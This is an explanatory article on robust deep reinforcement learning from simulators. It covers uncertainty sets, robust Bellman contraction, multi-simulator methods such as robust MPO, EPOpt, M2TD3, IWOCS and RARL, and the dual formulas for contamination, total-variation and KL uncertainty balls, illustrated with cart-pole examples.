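# Robust deep reinforcement learning from a single simulator: sample cost and convergence guarantees

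## The robust control problem and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error, guided only by a numerical reward. Engineers often run the trials in a simulator because trials on a real robot are slow and can damage it. The simulator never matches the real machine exactly, so a controller that works in the simulator can fail on the real machine. Robust reinforcement learning aims to find a controller that performs acceptably on every machine within a stated range, even the one on which it performs worst. Some methods do this by training on several altered copies of the simulator. Others work out the worst case using data from a single simulator, and for these methods the main questions are how much data they need and whether they converge.

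A standard test problem is the cart-pole. A cart runs along a track with a pole hinged on top, and the controller pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole upright. The simulator's programmer has to set the cart's mass, the pole's length and the friction. If the real pole is longer or the real bearing stiffer, the same push from the same position leads to a different angle a moment later, and a controller tuned to the simulated pole may not keep the real one upright. Engineers call this mismatch the sim-to-real gap. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a controller trained in an idealised environment may fail catastrophically after even small changes.

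### Decisions under one known model

Such a task is usually described as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states and a set of actions. For the cart-pole, a state consists of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Each state s and action a has a reward r(s, a) and a probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to each possible next state s′. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Together they are called the transition kernel, or the model. A policy is a rule for choosing an action based on the current state.

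Rewards arrive over time, and a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, sets how much later rewards count. The value function of a policy gives, for each starting state, the expected discounted total:

V(s) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

If no single reward exceeds 1, the total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ). That quantity, the effective horizon, is 100 when γ = 0.99, and it turns up in nearly every bound on how hard a problem is to learn. The Q-function is the same expected total with the first action also specified: Q(s, a) is what a policy earns by taking action a in state s and following its own rule afterwards. For the best policy, the Q-function satisfies the Bellman equation,

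Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where the sum runs over next states and V(s′) is the largest Q(s′, b) over actions b. Knowing this Q-function settles the control problem, since the best policy just picks the action with the highest entry.

A small example makes the sum concrete. Take one state and one action, with three possible next states whose values are 10, 6 and 0. One might think of a steady pole, a wobbling pole and a fallen one. The simulator moves to them with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, so the mean next-state value is

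0.5 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 + 0.1 × 0 = 7.4.

Q-learning, the classic algorithm for this setting, reaches the mean without knowing the probabilities. It keeps a table of Q-values, and each time it takes action a in state s and observes a next state s′, it moves one entry a little way towards a target:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − η) Q(s, a) + η [r(s, a) + γV(s′)].

The step size η lies between 0 and 1, and V(s′) comes from the current table. If the reward is 1 and γ = 0.9, the target in the example is 10, 6.4 or 1, depending on the next state. Its average is 1 + 0.9 × 7.4 = 7.66. The target is an unbiased estimate, meaning that it is right on average even though each individual target is wrong. The errors average out if the step size shrinks at a suitable rate.

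### When the model is uncertain

The robust problem replaces the single model with a set of models, called the uncertainty set, and the policy must perform well under all of them. The simulator's transition probabilities form the nominal model, which generates all the samples. The radius of the set limits how far its models may be from the nominal model, under a chosen measure of distance between probability distributions. The robust value of a policy is its lowest value under any model in the set, as if an opponent saw the policy and then chose the most damaging model. A model that gives this lowest value is called a worst-case kernel for that policy. The robust optimal policy is the one with the highest robust value.

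The uncertainty here concerns dynamics, meaning what happens after an action. The policy receives the true state, but the next state differs from what the simulator would produce. A separate line of research studies attacks on observations, in which somebody corrupts the sensor reading of the pole's angle, so the policy receives a false state while the pole itself obeys the simulated physics. A guarantee against one of these problems does not carry over to the other. Chen and colleagues also simplify the problem by keeping rewards fixed and known, because uncertain transitions are the main technical obstacle.

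One structural assumption does a great deal of work. An uncertainty set is rectangular if the opponent can choose the worst transition separately for each state and action, with no choice in one place restricting the choice in another. (The full name is (s, a)-rectangularity. A weaker form, s-rectangularity, requires independence only between states.) Under this assumption the robust problem has its own Bellman equation. The update on its right-hand side is the robust Bellman operator, T:

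(TQ)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × [the lowest Σ p(s′) V(s′) over distributions p in U(s, a)],

where U(s, a) holds the permitted next-state distributions for that state and action. The only change from the ordinary equation is the word "lowest". *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) describes the opponent's choice in this form as a local optimisation problem: one small minimisation per state and action, instead of one enormous minimisation over whole models. Iyengar and the pair Nilim and El Ghaoui proposed the first efficient ways of computing it in 2005, according to *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026).

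*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) illustrates what goes wrong without rectangularity. From a start state, one action leads to a good state with reward 1 and the other to a bad state with reward 0, after which play returns to the start. The policy's designer does not know which action is the good one, only that it stays the same throughout. If the policy can use only the current state, its best worst-case strategy is to choose between the actions with equal probability on every visit, which gives an expected return of about 2.37 when γ = 0.9. A policy with memory can choose at random once, observe which state follows, and pick the good action on every later visit, for an expected return of about 4.29. The best policy therefore depends on history, and a table indexed by states and actions cannot express it.

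A general uncertainty set also makes computation harder. Even finding the worst-case return of one given policy can be NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known or expected. Grand-Clément presents a proof that encodes the problem of deciding whether a network contains a round trip through every node exactly once as the opponent's attempt to keep the process away from one rewarding state for as long as possible. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* reports a 2024 result that the two rectangular structures are essentially the only ones that allow a general state-by-state decomposition, unless one also restricts the rewards.

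Rectangularity can make the robust value too pessimistic. In the same example, if the opponent chooses separately for each action, both actions lead to the bad state and the robust value drops to zero. The cart-pole has this problem too. A real pole has the same length in every state, but a rectangular set that covers all plausible poles also contains impossible poles that are long at one angle and short at the next. A policy that works for the whole set works for the real poles in it, but may be more cautious than they require. Nearly all the theory of learning from one simulator still assumes rectangularity, because nobody can solve the problem at scale without it.

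### Why repeated updates settle on one answer

If the nominal model is known, robust value iteration can compute the robust Q-function. It starts with any table and repeatedly applies the robust Bellman operator to every entry. This works because the operator is a γ-contraction, which means that applying it to any two tables reduces the distance between them to at most γ times what it was.

The argument is short. Take two tables whose entries differ by at most d.

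1. Their best-action values V and V′ also differ by at most d in every state, since changing each entry by at most d changes the largest entry by at most d.
2. For any one distribution p, the averages of V and V′ differ by at most d, because the weights in p add up to 1.
3. Now let p be the distribution that gives V′ its lowest average. Under that same p, the average of V is at most d higher, so the lowest average of V is at most d above the lowest average of V′. Swapping the two tables gives the reverse inequality.
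4. The rewards cancel, and multiplication by γ leaves a difference of at most γd.

Only the third step is unnecessary for the ordinary Bellman operator. The minimisation cannot amplify small errors. A tiny change in V can make the opponent switch to a completely different distribution, but the opponent searches the same set before and after the change, so the lowest average changes by at most d.

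It follows that the operator has exactly one fixed point, a table that it leaves unchanged. The distance between successive tables shrinks geometrically, so they converge to a limit, which is a fixed point. No other exists, because two fixed points at distance d would have to satisfy d ≤ γd, which forces d to be zero. It also follows that the error after k rounds is at most γᵏ times the initial error. With γ = 0.99, 688 rounds cut the error by a factor of a thousand, however many states there are.

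Grand-Clément points out that the contraction does not depend on rectangularity. A robust operator that optimises state by state has a unique fixed point with or without it, but rectangularity ensures that this fixed point is the value of a robust optimal policy. Under (s, a)-rectangularity, that policy can also be deterministic, with one action per state, and the same policy is optimal from every starting state.

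### What the learner may sample, and what counts as cost

Robust value iteration requires the numerical values of the nominal transition probabilities, but a learner has only samples. Model-based methods use the samples to estimate and store these probabilities, then run value iteration on the estimate. Model-free methods, such as Q-learning, update values or policies directly and never store a model, which takes much less memory. If each of the cart-pole's four variables is divided into ten bins, there are 10,000 states. With two actions, the Q-table has 20,000 entries, while the table of transition probabilities has 200 million. Chen and colleagues define an algorithm as model-free if it needs substantially less space than the full model would occupy, no matter how many samples it collects. For a robot with dozens of joints, even the Q-table would be too large, so deep reinforcement learning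 replaces it with a neural network. Representing values by a parameterised function, whether linear or neural, is called function approximation.

How the learner gets its samples matters just as much. With generative access, it can choose any state and action and draw a next state from there, as often as it likes. A physics simulator that lets the user set the pole's angle and speed provides this. With a single trajectory, the data come in sequence from one continuous run under a fixed policy, and the learner gets only the states that run visits. The difficulty then depends on two quantities, described in *Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Jiao and Li, 2025). The first is the long-run share of time that the run spends on its rarest state-action pair. If that share is one in 100,000, each new sample of the pair takes 100,000 steps on average. The second is the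 mixing time, which is roughly how long the starting state continues to affect where the run is. A guarantee proved under generative access does not directly apply to a single trajectory.

Sample complexity is the number of samples that suffices to bring the error below a stated accuracy ε with high probability. It counts draws from the simulator but not computing time, so a method can have low sample complexity even if it solves a hard optimisation problem after every draw. Under generative access, the total is the number of draws per state-action pair times the number of pairs. The coarse cart-pole above has 20,000 pairs, so a thousand draws for each makes 20 million.

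Some theorems bound the error in the robust Q-values, while others bound how far the learned policy's robust value falls below the optimum. If every Q-value is within ε of its true value, the policy that picks the action with the highest Q-value in each state can still fall short by as much as 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 200ε when γ = 0.99.

The central difficulty of learning from one simulator is that the samples come from the nominal model, while the update needs the worst model in the uncertainty set. In the running example, the simulator returns next-state values of 10, 6 and 0 in proportions that average 7.4, and more samples only make the estimate of 7.4 more precise. The robust update needs the lowest average that the uncertainty set permits, which is smaller whenever the set lets probability move from the better states to the worse. Using the lowest observed value instead would give 0, which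 is right only if the set lets the pole fall every time. Roy, Xu and Pokutta (2017) had already noted in *Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch* that the known-model methods fail here, since the set is centred on the nominal probabilities and the learner sees only individual next states drawn from them. Jiao and Li add that the worst-case distribution depends on the current value estimates, so it shifts as learning proceeds, and a correction computed for an early table may be wrong for a later one.

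## Training against several simulated models

One way to find the worst model is to write down a few candidates and simulate all of them. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Levine et al., 2019) does this with a method called robust MPO. The method simulates the next state under each candidate, so it doesn't have to infer a worst case from nominal samples. This requires extra simulation, and the protection depends on which candidates the engineer includes.

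### The update, step by step

Robust MPO modifies Maximum a posteriori Policy Optimization (MPO), which trains two neural networks. The critic estimates the Q-function. The actor is the policy, and it can output continuous actions, such as the exact force on the cart. For the cart-pole, the uncertainty set consists of three simulators with poles of 0.5, 1.9 and 2.1 metres, and the 0.5-metre simulator is also the nominal one. Training repeats five steps:

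1. The actor controls the nominal simulator, and the program stores each state, action and reward in a buffer.
2. The program takes a stored state and action and computes the next state under each of the three simulators.
3. In each of these next states the actor proposes an action, and an older copy of the critic estimates its Q-value. Using an older copy keeps the target from moving at every update.
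4. The lowest of the three estimates goes into the target, r + γ × (lowest Q-value), and the program adjusts the critic to bring Q(s, a) closer to it.
5. The program samples several actions in each stored state, gives exponentially more weight to those with higher Q-values, and trains the actor to reproduce the weighted sample.

Ordinary MPO runs the same loop but uses only the next state from the nominal simulator. Suppose the critic's value for the next state is 8 with the 0.5-metre pole, 7 with the 1.9-metre pole and 5 with the 2.1-metre pole. If the reward is 1 and γ = 0.99, ordinary MPO uses the target 1 + 0.99 × 8 = 8.92 and robust MPO uses 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95. The actor never controls a long pole during training, but the critic it learns from is trained on the long pole's next state whenever that state has a lower value. Since only the critic's target changes, the same change works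 in other actor-critic algorithms. Mankowitz and colleagues also made it to Stochastic Value Gradients and saw a similar improvement on two tasks.

One call per simulator is enough here because MuJoCo, the physics engine in these experiments, always computes the same next state from a given state and action. If outcomes were random, using one call per simulator could make the robust update too pessimistic. Suppose two identical simulators each return a next-state value of 0 or 10 with equal probability. Both average 5, so the update should use 5, but the lower of two single draws averages 2.5 because it is 10 only a quarter of the time. The program would then be guarding against chance outcomes as well as errors in the model.

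A milder version of the method replaces the lowest value with the average. In the example, the average of 8, 7 and 5 is 6.67, and the target becomes 7.60. Derman, Mankowitz and colleagues (2018) proposed this soft-robust objective in *Soft-Robust Actor-Critic Policy-Gradient* because they worried that worst-case policies are too conservative. They illustrate this with a choice between founding a startup, which may bring a fortune or bankruptcy, and teaching in a school for a low but safe income. A worst-case policy always chooses teaching because it considers only the possibility of bankruptcy. Their method lets the designer put a weight on each model in the set, and they prove that it converges to a local optimum. But averaging the models produces an ordinary Markov decision process with one averaged transition kernel, so the soft-robust value is not a lower bound on the return under any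 particular model.

### What the experiments measured

Mankowitz and colleagues tested robust MPO on nine simulated control tasks and on a simulated robot hand that turns a cube to a required orientation. In each task they varied one physical parameter, training with three values and testing with three others. They trained each agent five times on each task, for 30,000 episodes on the control tasks and 6,000 on the hand.

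| Task | Altered parameter | Training values | Test values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, balance | Pole length (m) | 0.5, 1.9, 2.1 | 2.0, 2.2, 2.3 |
| Cart-pole, swing up | Pole length (m) | 1.0, 1.4, 1.7 | 1.2, 1.5, 1.8 |
| Acrobot, swing up | First pole length (m) | 1.0, 1.025, 1.05 | 1.15, 1.2, 1.25 |
| Pendulum, swing up | Ball mass (kg) | 1.0, 1.1, 1.4 | 1.5, 1.6, 1.7 |
| Cheetah, run | Torso length (m) | 0.4, 0.45, 0.5 | 0.3, 0.325, 0.35 |
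| Hopper, hop | Calf length (m) | 0.32, 0.33, 0.34 | 0.4, 0.45, 0.5 |
| Hopper, stand | Calf length (m) | 0.32, 0.33, 0.34 | 0.4, 0.475, 0.5 |
| Walker, walk and run | Thigh length (m) | 0.225, 0.2375, 0.25 | 0.35, 0.375, 0.4 |
| Robot hand | Half the cube's width (m) | 0.025, 0.022, 0.02 | 0.021, 0.018, 0.015 |

The robust agent outperformed the non-robust one on all nine control tasks. The soft-robust agent outperformed the non-robust one on all except the cheetah task, but it did not outperform the robust agent. The paper plots the returns as bar charts and does not give the scores. On the robot hand, the robust agent's lead was larger for smaller cubes. Some of the robust policies were also qualitatively different. The robust walker learned to drag one leg, while the non-robust walker learned a regular gait.

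These results are encouraging, but they mostly do not test the worst-case guarantee. Of the 27 test values for the nine control tasks, 24 lie outside the range of the training values, where a guarantee over the three training simulators does not apply. The experiments measure how well a policy trained to be cautious about three models performs on a fourth. For the cheetah, all the test models had shorter torsos than the nominal model, whereas the altered training models had longer ones.

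The choice of nominal simulator also favoured the robust agent. The nominal simulator always used the smallest value in the set, which was usually the furthest from the test values. Mankowitz and colleagues say they chose it to highlight performance under large changes, and they repeated two tasks with the middle and largest values as the nominal model. The three agents then performed about equally on the cart-pole, but the robust agent kept a clear lead on the pendulum, where the middle value was still far from the test values. The robust agent never did worse than the non-robust one.

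A further test on these two tasks used models increasingly different from the nominal one. The soft-robust agent did better than the robust agent when the differences were small, but fell behind as they grew. This is roughly what one would expect, since the soft-robust agent maximizes average performance across models and the robust agent maximizes the minimum.

The robust agent sees three next states for every action, so its advantage might come from having more data. To test this, the team trained the non-robust agent for three times as many episodes on the cart-pole and the pendulum. Its performance did not improve and sometimes got worse, which they attribute to overfitting to the nominal simulator. This rules out the quantity of data as the explanation but not its variety, since the extra episodes all came from the same simulator. They therefore also trained the non-robust agent on randomly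 altered simulators. With 100 of them, it still did not outperform robust MPO on the pendulum.

*Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues, 2020) later extended the approach to tasks where the policy must also respect constraints. Changed dynamics can make a policy violate a constraint as well as earn less reward.

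### What K simulators cost

With K models in the uncertainty set, each update needs K next states instead of one, and K critic evaluations. The next states depend only on the stored state and action, so a program can compute them once and store them. The robot-hand experiment ran for 6,000 episodes of 200 steps, or 1.2 million steps, so three models require 3.6 million simulated transitions. Recomputing the next states for every batch takes many more simulator steps. With the batch size of 1,024 in these experiments, three models require 3,072 simulator steps per critic update.

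Mankowitz and colleagues explain in a footnote that they used three models because larger sets gave similar results and took more computation. That is reasonable when only one parameter is uncertain, but the number of models grows quickly with more uncertain parameters. Three values each for mass, length and friction give 27 combinations, and three values each for six parameters give 729.

The method also needs K simulators that can all start from the same state. The program has to load the positions and velocities from the nominal simulator into each altered copy, apply the same action and record the result. MuJoCo permits this, but a simulator that can only restart from the beginning of an episode does not. Even then, the loaded state may be physically impossible. If a hopper is standing on the ground in the nominal simulator and the altered copy has a longer calf, the same joint angles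 put its foot below the floor.

Learned models can replace the altered simulators, because a program can query a learned model from any state. Mankowitz and colleagues generated data from cart-poles with different pole lengths and pendulums with different masses, trained one transition model for each variant, and used these models as the uncertainty set. They varied the amount of data from 100 to a million points per variant. With little data, the models were too inaccurate and the policy performed poorly. With more data, it outperformed the policy trained on the true altered simulators, and with still more, the two policies performed similarly. They hypothesize that slightly wrong models scatter the next states around the correct ones, which exposes the critic to more bad cases than three exact simulators do.

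### Which models a finite set covers

Training against three simulators also protects against mixtures of them, in which chance decides at each step which simulator produces the next state. The expected next-state value under a mixture is a weighted average of the three simulators' values, so it cannot be lower than the lowest of them. With values of 8, 7 and 5, an even mixture of the last two simulators, which have the longer poles, gives 6, and no mixture gives less than 5. Adding every mixture to the set of models therefore leaves the robust Bellman operator unchanged for any value function. Since the operator has only one fixed point, the robust values are unchanged too.

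A pole of intermediate length is generally not a mixture of the listed poles. Suppose that after a push the 1.9-metre pole ends up at 4 degrees and the 2.1-metre pole at 3 degrees. A mixture of the two ends up at 4 degrees on some occasions and 3 on others, whereas a 2.0-metre pole ends up at around 3.5 degrees every time. The set covers this outcome only if the outcome's value is at least as high as the lowest value among the listed poles' outcomes.

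For a pole, that is probably true in most states, since the value tends to fall steadily as the tilt grows, but it isn't guaranteed in general. It can fail, for example, when a walking robot has to cross a gap between two stones. With short legs its foot lands on the near stone, with long legs it lands on the far one, and with medium legs it lands in the gap. A critic that checks only the short and long legs assigns a high value to a step that makes the medium-legged robot fall.

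Mankowitz and colleagues changed the longest cart-pole in the training set to 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5 metres and tested on poles of 2.0 to 2.3 metres. The robust agent was close to optimal when the longest training pole was near the test lengths. It did worse with the 3.5-metre pole, even though the training range then included the test lengths, but it still beat the non-robust agent. The researchers suggest that the agent had become robust to poles far from the ones in the test. They did not add models to fill the wider range, so the gap between the training lengths may also have contributed, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

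### When the worst simulator changes from state to state

A finite list can also make the policy too cautious. A list of three simulators is not rectangular, but the robust update treats it as rectangular by picking the worst simulator separately for each state and action. In effect, this replaces the list with every model that can be pieced together from the three. The coarse cart-pole has 20,000 state-action pairs, so there are 3 to the power of 20,000 such models, and nearly all of them describe physically impossible poles.

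The robust value can be much lower than the value in any single simulator on the list. Suppose a pole has to get through two difficult moments, and its final value is 10 if it stays steady, 6 if it wobbles and 0 if it falls. A short pole gets worse by one grade at the first moment only, and a long pole by one grade at the second moment only, so either pole alone ends up wobbling, with a value of 6. An opponent who uses the short pole at the first moment and the long pole at the second makes it worse by two grades. It falls, and the robust value is 0.

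Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson (2024) state the general inequality in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*. For each state and action, the robust optimal Q-value for the pieced-together set is at most the lowest of the optimal Q-values obtained by solving each simulator on the list separately. They also recall an older result that, if the set is rectangular and the policy uses only the current state, an opponent who changes the model at every step does no more damage than one who fixes a single model. This is consistent with the example because the fixed model that does the damage belongs to the pieced-together set and not to the original list.

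Experiments suggest that this extra caution can greatly reduce performance when the real system's parameters stay fixed. *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method* (Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2022) compared two methods built on the same underlying algorithm. M3DDPG chooses the worst physical parameters afresh in each update's target, while M2-DDPG keeps them fixed through an episode. In tests with fixed parameters, M2-DDPG had the higher worst-case return on 17 of 19 tasks, sometimes by a large margin, such as 649 against 109 on a cart-pole with an uncertain parameter.

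### What the convergence theorem covers

Mankowitz and colleagues prove that the robust update is a γ-contraction. Their version includes an entropy term that penalizes moving the policy far from its previous version. For a fixed policy, this term is the same on both sides and cancels, and the rest of the proof is the same as for robust value iteration. The proof applies to the exact operator, which computes every minimum and expectation correctly and stores the result without error.

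A neural network stores it only approximately. They also give a bound that includes this error. After N rounds, the policy's value falls short of the optimum by at most

2γε / (1 − γ)² + (2γᴺ⁺¹ / (1 − γ)) × (initial error),

where ε is the largest error in any state and any round between the exact update and what the network stored. The second term vanishes as N grows, but the first does not. With γ = 0.99, as in the experiments, it equals 19,800ε. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, no policy can fall short by more than 100, so the bound says nothing unless ε is below about 0.005. Training does not control ε directly either. It reduces the average squared error over states in the buffer, whereas ε is a maximum over all states. The theorem shows that the target is well defined, and the evidence that the network gets near it is experimental.

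### Other ways to choose the models

*EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016), which preceded robust MPO, samples simulated models instead of using a fixed list. For each update, it draws 240 sets of physical parameters from a continuous distribution, runs one episode with each, and trains the policy on only the worst episodes, typically the worst tenth. An update can therefore take 240,000 simulator steps, but the policy learns from only about 24,000 of them. On a one-legged hopper, policies trained with a single torso mass became unstable when the mass changed slightly, while the EPOpt policy performed almost equally well for masses from 3 to 9. Because the objective averages over the worst tenth of episodes, the policy can still fail disastrously on a rare combination of parameters.

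M2TD3, the main method of Tanabe and colleagues, searches a continuous range of physical parameters for the worst ones. Its critic takes the parameters as an extra input, so the program can calculate how a small change in mass or friction would affect the estimated return. The method simultaneously adjusts the policy to raise this estimate and the parameters to lower it. The search can get stuck at parameters that are only locally the worst, so the method keeps five candidates and replaces any that come too close together or are rarely the worst. Each step needs only one simulator transition. On a cart-pole with uncertain pole mass, worst-case return was 577 with one candidate, 822 with five and 907 with ten. M2TD3 had a higher worst-case return than training on randomly drawn parameters in 13 of the 19 tasks.

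Zouitine and colleagues returned to a finite list of models but let it grow. Their method, Incremental Worst-Case Search (IWOCS), trains an ordinary agent on one model and then searches the whole parameter range for the model on which the resulting policy does worst. It adds that model to the list, trains another ordinary agent on it, and forms a new policy from the lowest Q-values across the list. It stops when the search finds no model on which the policy does worse than those Q-values predict. The lowest Q-values can only fall as the list grows, so they converge, but not necessarily to the robust values. In ten runs on a task where a humanoid stands up, four stopped after one round with a worst-case return of 56,700, while the other six ended between 68,800 and 74,600.

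On average, IWOCS still did better than M2TD3. On a scale where 0 is a non-robust agent and 1 is M2TD3, it averaged 1.88 over 11 tasks, or 2.04 with an exhaustive grid search for the worst model. Much of this lead comes from two hopper tasks, without which the averages are 1.08 and 1.22. IWOCS did clearly worse than M2TD3 on two tasks with a four-legged robot.

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) uses external forces instead of altered simulator parameters. A second policy, the adversary, pushes the robot at chosen points, such as the hopper's foot, and earns reward when the robot does badly. Forces can mimic parameter changes because extra friction, for instance, acts much like a force against the direction of motion. The method (RARL) needs one simulator that accepts external forces, and a limit on the force serves as the radius. In the paper's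 tests, the resulting policies coped better with changed mass and friction than policies trained without an adversary.

RARL trains the two policies in turn, holding one fixed while the other improves. Tanabe and colleagues show with a small example that this can diverge. One player picks x to maximise y² − x² + 3xy, and the other picks y to minimise it. The solution is x = y = 0. But if y starts at 1, the best reply is x = 1.5, then y = −2.25, then x = −3.375, so the players move further from the solution each time. In their experiments, RARL often failed to learn a usable policy. They had changed it so that the adversary chose physical parameters instead of forces, so these results are evidence about training the policies in turn more than about the use of forces.

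| Method | Models in training | What the simulator must allow | Limited to a finite set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust MPO | A fixed list, usually three | Each altered copy can start from any stored state | Yes, plus mixtures |
| EPOpt | 240 new draws per update | Setting parameters before each episode | No |
| M2TD3 | A continuous range | Setting parameters before each episode | No |
| IWOCS | A growing list | Setting parameters before each episode | At any one time, but the search covers a range |
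| RARL | One model with learned forces | External forces at chosen points | No |

### The case for physical parameters

With several simulators, an engineer can express uncertainty in physical terms, using known manufacturing tolerances or a mechanic's estimate of how much a joint loosens with age. Each altered simulator then describes a machine that could exist. A longer pole, for example, changes the motion consistently in every state, at least until the robust update starts mixing models with different pole lengths. Tanabe and colleagues give the example of mass-produced robot arms that differ slightly from one another and need a common controller.

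Altered simulators also produce next states that the nominal one never would. MuJoCo always returns the same next state for a given state and action, so repeated sampling from the nominal simulator never produces the angle that a longer pole would reach. Deep methods that use only one simulator need another source of such states, or an uncertainty set that excludes them.

It is difficult to know which parameters to vary. Pinto and colleagues argue that nobody can list every way in which a simulator might differ from reality, but an incomplete list can still help. Rajeswaran and colleagues trained a policy for a simulated hopper, varying friction, damping and inertia but keeping torso mass fixed. The policy still worked over a broad range of masses, though it was less robust than one trained with varying mass as well.

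## Choosing an uncertainty set that one simulator can serve

An engineer who does not know which physical parameters are wrong can instead set a bound on the error in the transition probabilities. *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Panaganti and Kalathil, 2022) uses a ball around the nominal model, which is the set of all valid models within a given radius of it. In the running example, the simulator gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to next states worth 10, 6 and 0. The ball for that state and action contains every nearby triple of probabilities, such as 0.45, 0.42 and 0.13.

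A ball holds infinitely many models, so a program cannot try each one the way robust MPO tries its three simulators. For the common distances, it can instead solve the dual problem, which maximizes a formula containing only the nominal distribution and one unknown number. The maximum equals the lowest average over the ball. *Model-Free Robust Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis* (Wang, Zou and Wang, 2024) uses duals to avoid searching over infinitely many distributions. The simulator already samples from the nominal distribution, so one simulator is enough in principle.

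The radius of the ball is a design choice, and it has to cover errors in the simulator itself, such as a wrong pole length, rather than sampling error. Drawing more samples from the simulator does not correct these errors. Grand-Clément introduces uncertainty sets through a different case, in which the set holds every model that is plausible given a limited dataset and can shrink as data accumulate.

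### Moving probability to the worst state

The simplest set is R-contamination, which Wang and Zou (2021), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, took from robust statistics. It contains every distribution of the form (1 − R)p + Rq, where p is the nominal next-state distribution, q is any distribution at all, and R is the radius, between 0 and 1. *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this as nature disturbing the transition arbitrarily with a small probability. The opponent does most damage by putting all of q on the state with the lowest value, so

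lowest average = (1 − R) E[V] + R min V.

E[V] is the average value under the nominal model, and min V is the lowest value of any state in the problem. If that minimum is the fallen pole's 0, then R = 0.2 gives 0.8 × 7.4 + 0.2 × 0 = 5.92. This calculation doesn't require searching for an unknown number, which helps explain why *Statistical Convergence of Transformer Encoder-Accelerated Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses this set.

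The total variation distance between two distributions p and q over next states is ½ Σ |q(s′) − p(s′)|. The factor of one half makes the distance equal to the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. A total variation ball of radius σ therefore lets the opponent move up to a total probability of σ from any next states to any others.

Jiao and Li build the worst case directly from this budget. Moving a unit of probability from a state with value v to the lowest-value state lowers the average by v − min V, so the opponent takes probability from the highest-value next state first, then from the second highest, and so on until the budget runs out. In the example, the opponent takes all of σ = 0.2 from the steady pole, which changes the probabilities to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 and lowers the average to 5.4.

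To turn this into a formula, let τ be the value of the state at which the budget runs out. Split each loss v − min V into v − τ and τ − min V. All the probability on states above τ has moved, so the first parts add up to the same loss as lowering every value above τ to τ. The second part is the same for every unit moved, so it adds up to σ(τ − min V). Hence

lowest average = max over τ of { E[min(V, τ)] − σ(τ − min V) }.

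With σ = 0.2 the best τ is 10, which gives 7.4 − 0.2 × 10 = 5.4 again. With σ = 0.6 the opponent takes all 0.5 of the steady pole's probability and another 0.1 from the wobbling pole, so the best τ drops to 6 and the formula gives 5.4 − 0.6 × 6 = 1.8. Any other τ gives a number below the true worst case, so a learner that has the expectation right but τ slightly wrong is too cautious.

Papers use different conventions for the distance and the penalty, and mixing them changes the answer. Wang, Zou and Wang define the distance with the factor of one half but write the penalty with σ/2, which is correct only when the distance is the full sum of absolute differences. In the example, their formula would give 6.4, the correct answer for a radius of 0.1. *Robust Actor–Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty* (Huang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses the half-sum with the full σ,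 as we do here.

A contamination set always lies inside the total variation ball of the same radius, so total variation is the more conservative choice, because the worst case over a larger set cannot be higher. Wang and Zou note the inclusion but conclude that total variation is less conservative. Under contamination, the opponent has to take the same fraction of probability from every next state, including the fallen pole, which wastes some of the change it is allowed to make. This is why the example gives 5.92 under contamination and 5.4 under total variation.

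### Reweighting what the simulator produces

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares probabilities by their ratio:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(s′) log [q(s′)/p(s′)].

The KL ball of radius ρ contains every q for which this is at most ρ. Wang, Gadot and colleagues (2024), in *Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs*, find its worst member with a Lagrange multiplier, which amounts to charging the opponent a price λ for each unit of divergence. The opponent then minimises Σ q(s′)V(s′) + λ KL(q‖p). Setting the derivative for each q(s′) to zero, with the probabilities constrained to add up to 1, gives

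q(s′) = p(s′) e^(−V(s′)/λ) / Z, where Z = E[e^(−V/λ)].

This operation is called exponential tilting, and λ is its temperature. It leaves every possible next state with some probability, but uses smaller multipliers for states with higher values. At λ = 5 the multipliers for the steady, wobbling and fallen poles are 0.135, 0.301 and 1. Multiplying by the nominal probabilities gives 0.068, 0.120 and 0.100, and dividing by their sum of 0.288 gives the new distribution, 0.235, 0.418 and 0.347. Its divergence from the nominal distribution is about 0.27, and its average value, about 4.86, is the worst case for a ball of that radius.

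In practice the engineer sets the radius and the program has to find the temperature. Write q_λ for the tilted distribution. Substituting its definition shows that, for any q,

(average of V under q) + λ KL(q‖p) = −λ log Z + λ KL(q‖q_λ).

The last term is never negative, and KL(q‖p) is at most ρ inside the ball. The average of V under q is therefore at least −λ log Z − λρ, whatever λ is, and the best choice of λ reaches the true minimum:

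lowest average = max over λ ≥ 0 of { −λ log E[e^(−V/λ)] − λρ }.

For a radius of 0.273, λ = 3 gives 4.46, λ = 5 gives 4.86 and λ = 10 gives 4.13. If the expectation is exact, a wrong temperature λ underestimates the worst-case value, as a wrong τ does.

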